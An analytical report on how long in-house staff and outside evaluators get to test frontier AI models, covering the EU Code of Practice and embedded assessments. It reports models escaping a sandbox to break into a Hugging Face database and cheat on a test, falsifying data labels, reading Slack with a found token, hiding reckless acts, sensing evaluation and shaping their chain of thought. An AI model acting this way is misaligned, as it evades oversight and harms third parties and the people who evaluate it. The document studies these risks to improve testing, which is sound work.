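In a passage titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic says that its staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. It also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

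Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come through software the model had helped repair. The first doesn't depend on that software. The company's sabotage report likewise relies on alignment tests, experience with earlier models, and the model's limited ability to hide its goals, and says none of these would be sufficient alone.

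In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi objects to the growing automation of these evaluations and says that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. Opus 4.6 saturated the company's hacking tests, solving nearly everything in one standard set within 30 attempts.

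The tests of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher had also become uninformative, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees instead. It reported that none of them believed the model could fully do the job, now or with near-term improvements. Five had at first said that it could or soon would. When staff contacted them, all five either explained that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The final result may reflect their views fairly, but it is weaker evidence than a test that the model clearly failed.

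Anthropic's staff were in a similar position to Apollo. Their existing tests no longer gave useful results, in this case because the model scored too highly on them, and harder tests would take time to build. Early access to checkpoints helps only if the team notices the problem in time and has people free to work on it.

### A longer run or a shared shortage

Anthropic's in-house team had access to both models earlier than the outside evaluators did. It tested checkpoints during fine-tuning, while UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 a week before release and Apollo received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. Starting early let staff see evaluation awareness emerging and change their tests, using the realism filter, before they produced the final results.

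How much earlier they started is unknown, because Anthropic describes its testing by stage of training and gives no start date. It also doesn't say when either final version was ready. If the checkpoints that Apollo received on 24 and 26 January were the newest available, the released version of Opus 4.6 was at most 12 days old at launch. This is only a rough guess, because a developer can share an older checkpoint while its own staff work on a newer one.

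The passage about time pressure makes it more plausible that staff were also short of time with the version that shipped. They had to analyse results and repair tests, and a separate team had to review the findings before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made their decision. But Anthropic doesn't state which version staff were working on when time ran short, or how many days they had. Its documents are much better evidence of lengthy in-house testing on earlier checkpoints than of any particular testing time for the final one.

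The shortage of time also affected the two sides differently. Apollo could decline to give a verdict, and Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic's process required it to decide the model's risk level before release, so its staff had to use their judgement where its tests were no longer conclusive.

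## In-house time with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic gave no start date for its in-house tests of Opus 4.6, but some dates are public for two stronger models from 2026. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI's staff had a version of GPT-6 Astra for at least four weeks before its release, while one outside evaluator had three days and another had six. In-house staff therefore had much longer with Astra than these evaluators did, if early versions count. How long in-house staff had with the final version of either model is unknown.

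Neither company says in its main account of these releases how many days it tested the model in-house. Anthropic explains how it decided to release Mythos Preview and gives the date of its first internal use. OpenAI describes a long series of in-house tests in Astra's system card but doesn't say how long they took.

### Working out a minimum from dates

Dated events can still set a minimum length for the testing window. If staff were using or testing a version of the model on a certain day, the window opened on or before that day. The time from the earliest such day to release is therefore a lower bound, and evidence of earlier testing would raise it.

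The same method gives a minimum for the gap between the two sides. If e is the earliest date on which staff are known to have had the model, r is the release date and w is the length of an outside evaluator's window, then

gap ≥ (r − e) − w

This bound covers only calendar time with any checkpoint.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts a review of Mythos Preview before internal use | 23 February at the latest | 43 |
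| Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 24 February | 42 |
| METR tests an early version | March | 7 to 37 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra | 6 August | 28 |
| OpenAI publishes that conclusion | 7 August | 27 |
| Many Astra workloads are still paused | 18 August | 16 |
| OpenAI names Astra Critical | 1 September | 2 |
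| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September | 0 |

Testing time for Mythos Preview has to be counted up to its announcement because Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in defending that software.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early signs in training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. It worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to wide internal use. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card, a team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent aims that conflicted with Anthropic's, and staff began using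 it on 24 February.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that this behaviour emerged only in later, monitored internal use. The company had been most concerned about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test in advance. Running a dozen sets of tests at once allows a lot of testing in one day, but it does little to reveal behaviour that appears only late in a long task.

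The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage saying that staff came to use the model widely, often giving it more access and less supervision than earlier models. The model was usually reliable, but when it went wrong, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions of it seemed to hide that they had done so.

Anthropic also ran many formal tests, including two biology trials of how much the model helps people, attempts to exploit a recent version of Firefox, and a large automated audit of the model's behaviour. UK AISI allows several weeks for trials with human participants. The search for software flaws lasted about a month, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and by Anthropic's count the model found thousands of serious ones. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not reported how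 many it had confirmed.

Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview for hacking, weapons-related knowledge, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR tested an early version in March. If its access also began that month, METR got the model 5 to 35 days after Anthropic's staff did. Before the announcement, it may therefore have had the model for almost as long as the staff, or for only about a week. Mythos Preview is good evidence that in-house teams have a long time to test a model, but poor evidence that they have much longer than outside evaluators.

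After six weeks of in-house testing, Anthropic was still unsure about some questions concerning Claude Mythos Preview. The model's abilities had grown faster than the previous trend, and the company had to judge whether AI was already speeding up its own research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It concluded that this had not happened, but was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

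Anthropic was more confident about alignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. The 24-hour review's failure to catch occasional recklessness is some reason for caution about that argument, but not a decisive one. Such recklessness is different from a consistent hidden aim, and the full assessment drew on weeks of further evidence.

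### At least four weeks with Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after in-house tests "over the past few days" and assessments by experts. It ran further tests and classified the model as Critical on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still declining to give a release date that day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

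OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first statement, or 19 working days counting 7 August but not launch day. This is a lower bound on the testing time because the tests behind the statement were already under way. OpenAI called them its "latest" evaluations, which suggests that there had been earlier rounds. Astra was already in training by the time of the Hugging Face incident in July, after which OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks. Staff may well have been testing checkpoints that month, but OpenAI doesn't say when they started.

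However, staff could not make full use of the 27 days. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to secure environments first, so safety tests probably lost less time than other research.

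OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, which suggests that at least some outside testing had yet to start. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days, and on two of them it had a fast connection and access to the model's chain of thought. SecureBio had six calendar days. The in-house window was at least 24 days longer than Apollo's (9 times as long) and 21 days longer than SecureBio's (4.5 times as long). These ratios compare staff time with any version of the model to outsiders' time with late versions, so they don't show who had longer with the near-final model.

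A fast connection still let Apollo run enough tests within days to measure a rare behaviour. In one scenario, Apollo asked Astra to help with simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this evaluation awareness and the limited testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. UK AISI also said that limited testing time had made its study of whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning less thorough. It did not complete the monitoring tests in which the model acts over many steps.

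OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, so a fixed launch date alone doesn't explain Apollo's three days. The near-final version may have existed only shortly before release, in which case staff had little time with it too, or OpenAI may have had it for a while before sharing it. How fairly OpenAI treated outsiders depends on which explanation is correct, and OpenAI could settle that by publishing the date Astra's training ended.

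### What staff had besides days

Staff can use early checkpoints to find faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim checkpoints worked this out from a label in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly because of this flaw. An outside evaluator that receives only the last version has less chance to find such a fault before relying on the test for its final results.

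Checkpoints also show how a behaviour develops. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought much better than earlier models, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. For example, when told to think about something else, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly. A tester with only the final version could measure the ability but would not see when it appeared, and that timing is a useful clue to its cause.

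Training records can also help identify the cause. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning when grading it in training. METR had needed a written assurance from OpenAI for a similar claim about GPT-5. For Mythos Preview, the in-house evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes reviews of the training environments and monitoring of the training data. Anthropic's staff could also examine the model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that this examination showed the model suspected it was being tested, but did not write so in its reasoning, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests.

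Employees' everyday work provides more realistic test material than most invented scenarios. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of its programming tool, had Astra produce the next turn in each, and simulated the results of any tools it used. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

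At that rate, a tester with 1,000 equally realistic tasks would have about a 53% chance of finding no serious case, and would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's advantage over outside evaluators is its archive of employees' conversations, most of which can be ready before a new model exists. An outside evaluator with a similar archive could run the same test quickly. One weakness of the simulation is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

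Some tests do need long access to the model. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the browser's security protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The two stages had to run one after the other, and their 41 hours would have taken up more than half of Apollo's three days, not counting any time spent working out what was wrong with the first result.

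Other work depends mainly on computing power. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. That equals about 310 chips running continuously for 27 days, or 2,000 chips for a little over four days.

In-house staff also work for the organisation that can postpone a release. OpenAI used the weeks after 7 August to strengthen and test its safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of what it found about the model's hacking abilities, although its safety policy did not require this. Apollo could not delay the launch to get another month. Testers inside a company may not have that power either, as OpenAI's team found with GPT-4o, so their advantage depends on whether leaders are willing to act on what they find.

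### Results that go out of date

Staff test the model while it is still changing, so a long in-house window yields less evidence about the released version than its length suggests. With Mythos Preview, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved", as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, but added that reckless and deceptive behaviours did not seem completely absent. Much of what staff learned in those six weeks therefore concerned versions that outside partners would never use.

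Testing the early versions was still useful, because the incidents gave Anthropic specific behaviours to look for in later ones. It built tests of destructive actions for the final model, and some of these tests replayed real programming sessions. But time spent on the early versions doesn't count as time spent testing the final one. Anthropic says the results in its system card come from the final version unless it states otherwise. If that version was ready only a week or two before 7 April, staff had to run many of the reported tests quickly, as they did under time pressure with Opus 4.6.

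Astra probably changed during its time in-house too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. A July test might therefore have found Astra more willing to break rules than the released model was. The early finding about its hacking ability seems to have held up better, as findings about abilities usually do. Further tests in August supported it.

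OpenAI's staff appear to have had at least several days with a fully trained Astra, since they built two of their alignment tests after training ended. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the test measures whether Astra tries to get around the refusal. It never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of attempts. Staff had to design these tests, run them and write up the results before 3 September. With models to help them, they could have done this within a week, so the tests don't show that they had the finished model for long.

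Both companies also corrected their documents after release. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test on 22 September, 19 days after launch, because staff had run the test with the wrong configuration. Anthropic published its alignment risk update with the announcement of Mythos Preview and clarified on 10 April that, in one exercise, staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Such corrections are normal in long technical documents and don't prove that anyone was rushed, but they show that even with several weeks of in-house access, the companies lacked the time or attention to catch every mistake before publication.

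*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a model in Anthropic's August 2026 report that the company intends only for internal use and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Staff can test such a model for as long as they use it, but outside evaluators who depend on access shortly before a public release might never test it.

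## The EU Code of Practice and its 20 business days

Apollo and SecureBio each had less than a week to test GPT-6 Astra. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is an attempt to give testers more time. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The figure is not a legal minimum, and it applies to a developer's own testers as well as to outsiders.

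### What the text asks for

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, according to the experts' statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says in an appendix on testing that a developer must give the people who evaluate its model access, information, time, and resources such as computing power and engineering support.

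The Code requires enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. The Code gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example of what is long enough for most risks and evaluation methods.

The Code therefore requires signatories to give appropriate time. Charnock and colleagues correctly write in one passage that the Code calls 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Elsewhere they overstate the provision, writing that the Code requires signatories to provide at least that long and referring to a "minimal requirement".

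Given the 20-day example, a developer that gave evaluators five days would still have to argue that its risk or its method was unlike most. That argument is easy to make for automated biology questions already run on ten earlier models, but hard for a new test of whether a model schemes. Signatories also accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, assessing and reducing serious risks, so a launch date would be a poor reason to shorten testing. A very new method may need more than 20 days.

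The time provision applies to "model evaluation teams" in general, and a separate clause extends it to independent outside evaluators. If the Code had existed in May 2024, the one week OpenAI's staff had for their main tests of GPT-4o would have fallen well short of its example of 20 business days.

The provision doesn't specify which checkpoint the 20 business days start with, so a developer could count days that an evaluator spent on an early version. It also doesn't set an amount of effort. Twenty business days is 8 person-weeks for a team of two and 80 for a team of twenty, and the provision only requires "adequate" staffing. A developer may accept an outside evaluator's word that it has enough people.

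The 20-day example also applies only to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. During development, signatories run lighter checks, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. Those checks don't have to meet the appendix's standards.

### Who has to follow it

Signing the Code is voluntary. The law behind it, the EU's AI Act, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models and reduce the serious risks they find. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

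CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. But the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer could give evaluators 20 business days and still fail to comply with the Act if the tests were poor.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A short testing window is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to argue that a rushed evaluation failed to meet the duty in Article 55. It could cite the 20-day example as support.

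### When a developer can do without outsiders

Besides testing in-house, signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model or they cannot find suitable evaluators.

Developers make the safety comparison one risk at a time. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. A developer might therefore skip outside tests for manipulation and still need them for hacking. To count a model as similarly safe, it has to meet three conditions:

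- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

This exemption suits minor updates and smaller, cheaper models. It shouldn't cover a new flagship model in any field where it is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

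The choice of reference model is a weak point. Any model that was on the market before the chapter came out can qualify, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. o3 meets the date condition, although its testers reportedly had only days with it. A developer could skip outside testing of a modest new model by comparing it with an older one whose testing was rushed. If the older model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

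A developer that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and those who need confidential information must agree to protect it. The developer must search early and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. Dave Kasten describes evaluators getting 10 to 14 days' notice, which would be hard to defend as an early search.

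The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This is separate from the 20 business days the Code gives as an example for testing. A developer that followed both examples and had no evaluators lined up would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, plus time for contracts and security checks.

### How earlier testing windows compare

Twenty business days is four calendar weeks if no public holiday falls within them. Most of the outside tests with known dates were much shorter. METR stopped testing o1-preview after six days, and it had seven days with GPT-4.5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 seven days before release. Apollo had at most eight working days with Opus 4.6 before launch day and three days with Astra.

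GPT-5 comes closest to the example. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release, which gave it exactly 20 working days if OpenAI kept access open until the day before launch. METR shared its preliminary results on the 17th of those days.

In-house teams didn't always have 20 business days with a single version either. OpenAI's staff had at least four weeks with Astra, and Anthropic's had at least six with Mythos Preview, but both figures include time with early checkpoints.

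Some developers report longer outside tests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies, relying largely on their answers to a survey. The table gives the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release.

| Developer and model | Longest outside window | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Nine named, including METR and Apollo |
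| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Not named |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | Not named |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No duration | UK AISI and Apollo |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No duration | A Chinese state research academy |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | None mentioned |

The two longest windows come from the two companies that didn't name their evaluators, so nobody can ask those evaluators to confirm what they received. OpenAI's answer is easier to trust because it is consistent with METR's statement that it worked on GPT-5 for three weeks. A long window can also come with other limits. Google DeepMind and xAI both capped how many requests evaluators could make, and Google DeepMind's own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports.

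xAI's answer conflicts with a claim that Charnock and colleagues made in January 2026. They wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, yet five weeks is 25. They worked from public information and acknowledge that it may not reflect the access companies really give. Neither source covers the models released since, so the comparison is best read as a snapshot of 2025.

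### What more time allows

Charnock and colleagues divide outside tests into those lasting one to three weeks and those lasting 20 business days or more. The shorter period is enough for public benchmarks and a rough idea of what a model can do. The longer one leaves time to build tests specific to the model and to repeat runs until the results are statistically sound.

Extra time can also correct results that make a model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator with more context and more runs is less likely to mistake a fluke for a real ability. This should matter to developers, because a false alarm can delay a launch.

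Twenty business days is a sensible planning figure, but it isn't a measured threshold, and the boundary between the two periods is somewhat arbitrary. The shorter range ends at three weeks, or 15 business days, only one working week before the longer range begins. An evaluator with ready-made tests may finish in two weeks, while one that has to develop new experiments may need more than four.

Time is one of three parts of the access that Charnock and colleagues describe. The others are how deeply evaluators can examine the model and how much the developer tells them. The paper combines all three into levels:

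| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary queries, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, chain of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about in-house results | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls and word probabilities | Adds in-house test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days |
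| 3 | Adds the model's internal activity and full access to its safety filters | Adds full in-house reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They regard level 1 as the minimum under the Code and think developers could offer level 2 today. Level 3 would be new, since they know of no outside evaluator that has had such full access to a closed model.

But their treatment of time is inconsistent. They describe level 1 as giving evaluators "minimal time", too little to rerun tests or design new ones. Yet they allot it at least 20 business days, the same as level 2, and say elsewhere that this length of time makes such work possible. The levels are more useful for comparing depth of access than for deciding how long a test should last.

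Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. If the true rate is p and the tester asks n times, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of 2% and 1,000 attempts, the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, and halving it would take 4,000 attempts. A tester who can see the probability that the model assigns to each answer can read the rate from a single query. This works well for one-word answers but helps much less with tasks where a model writes and runs code for hours, because the outcome depends on thousands of successive choices. Evaluators often have the least time to repeat those long tasks.

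More information can also save time, as METR's trouble with o1's undocumented tool formats showed. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need time to use it. Apollo could do little with a thousand pages of in-house results in three days. Information also can't always replace deeper access. Someone who can only send queries may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, even if they know everything about the training data.

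### Objections to longer outside tests

Companies objected to the Code's provisions on outside testing while it was still in draft. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft complained that developers would have to give outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access, which it argued went far beyond existing norms. It wanted the Code to recognise methods used after release, such as outside research and bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws. The document names no author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

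Bug bounties avoid the rush before a launch, and they bring in far more people than any evaluator employs. But they can't inform the decision whether to release a model. If the developer publishes the model for download, it can't take back the copies after someone finds a dangerous ability.

In April 2025 Microsoft went further, arguing in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that outside assessment should be optional, because the Act allows internal or external testing and few evaluators were qualified. Microsoft would encourage an outside test before release only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified evaluator was available.

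The final Code has exemptions that resemble Microsoft's conditions on risk and availability, although this doesn't show that Microsoft's submission had any effect. The Code has no exemption for developers with strong in-house teams, so a developer can't justify excluding outside evaluators by saying that its own staff know the model better or have had it longer.

How much a longer window delays a release depends on when the window starts. Apollo received its second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Monday 26 January 2026. Twenty business days from then would have ended on Friday 20 February, so Anthropic could have released the model on 23 February instead of 5 February, a delay of 18 days. Anthropic could have avoided the delay by giving Apollo a checkpoint on 8 January, but that version might have differed more from the final one. A developer can also run outside tests alongside its own, so the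 20 days need not add to the in-house schedule.

Longer tests take up more of the time of employees who answer questions, fix access problems and supervise security. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned in early 2025 that compulsory outside assessments could create bottlenecks. The summary names no author, but Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) links it to Google's German subsidiary.

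Longer tests could create bottlenecks, since the same few evaluators test most of the leading models. An evaluator that can handle only one test at a time could complete about 13 four-week tests a year, compared with 52 one-week tests. Training and funding more evaluators would partly address this, but a testing window can't do that by itself.

The burden on developers looks more manageable. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage judged even the draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each outside test. They also suggest that shared standards would reduce the time developers and evaluators spend negotiating terms.

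The AI Evaluator Forum published one such standard, AEF-1, in 2025. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside tests, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested. It also recommends that developers share system prompts, in-house results, known weaknesses and training information when relevant to the test. However, Charnock and colleagues rely on the EU Code for their 20-day figure.

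Giving evaluators deeper access to a model can create security risks. An evaluator that can fine-tune the model, or use a version that rarely refuses, may learn how to get around its safeguards, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

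Most of these risks depend on how deep the access goes. An evaluator limited to ordinary queries could leak little more after four weeks than after three. For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically, and having them read the most sensitive documents on the premises. The Code also protects evaluators by barring developers from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without permission. That makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions that outsiders use to test it.

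The longer a test lasts, the more the model may change before release. METR had this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even in two weeks. Charnock and colleagues raise the objection but offer no specific answer. Evaluators could spend the first 15 of the 20 days building and repairing tests on an early checkpoint, then use the last five to run them on the final version. UK AISI did something similar on a smaller scale with Opus 4.6. This split would work only if the developer finished the model at least a week before launch and did not change it again.

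## Evaluators placed inside the companies

Even a testing window of 20 business days usually starts late, when the model is nearly ready to release. Embedded assessments are meant to start earlier, with outside evaluators working inside the company while it trains its models and uses them internally. Anthropic and OpenAI hosted small embedded assessments in 2026, and in September their chief executives promised much more. In November, OpenAI and Apollo Research announced that six of Apollo's staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is far more effort than the earlier assessments involved, but it isn't a four-month testing window for any one model, and Apollo's access is narrower than the September promise suggested.

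### Starting during training

Outside evaluators usually test a late checkpoint remotely, as METR (2026) did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An embedded evaluator could instead query checkpoints as training produces them, read training transcripts and see how the model behaves when employees use it. By the time the final checkpoint exists, the evaluator would have working tests and a list of behaviours to look for. That head start might have helped Apollo, which had no time to develop the new experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6.

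However, an evaluator who arrives when training begins gets no more time with the finished model that people will use than one who arrives when training ends.

Apollo bases its version of the proposal on four claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it says a developer must be able to make all of them with confidence to continue safely:

- Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, for example by undermining the controls on itself or its successors.
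- Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- If the model reasoned about doing it, someone would notice.

Only the second resembles an ordinary test before release. Outside evaluators can't check the first without training records, or the third without logs of what the model did inside the company, no matter how many weeks they have with the finished model.

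UK AISI has also suggested testing at intervals throughout a system's life, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, after a major update, or when a new tool is added.

### What a test of the final checkpoint could have caught

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models involved were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. To cheat on a test of hacking ability, they escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that included the answers.

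*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026), published on 29 September, argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. The paper gave three reasons why such tests fall short. First, some of the worst dangers may appear during internal deployment, for instance if a misaligned model tampers with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, there is the problem of evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) had already cited in May as a reason to give outsiders deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

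The unreleased model attacked another company before there was any release for testing to precede, and that timing alone supports Apollo's point.

Apollo's claim is a little too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's remote test the month before had already revealed the model's unusually high rate of cheating, so a test shortly before release could detect the tendency that led to the attack. It couldn't show that OpenAI's isolated environment had a way out, because METR was not testing that environment.

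Someone who tests only the public product can also miss a tendency that the model shows in other setups. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs in an internal setup and 0.05% in the public one. In 100 runs, a tester has a 99.4% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once in the internal setup, but only about a 5% chance in the public one. The low public rate is good for customers, but they can learn little from it about what could happen inside the company.

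Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees had access to the environment and did not stop the models from escaping. An outsider would have had to examine the right system at the right moment and persuade the company to act.

### How much work the assessments involved

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

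Two exercises followed at OpenAI in July and August. Both involved METR and Redwood Research, but they appear to have been separate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

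The other exercise was a review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The reviewers had what they called a deep level of access to OpenAI's internal infrastructure. In contrast, Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators of the attack could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly.

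The table converts each assessment into person-weeks on the assumption that everyone worked full time throughout.

| Assessment | People | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, summer 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site | about 4 |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | 2 | 16 working days | about 6 |
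| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | about 104 |

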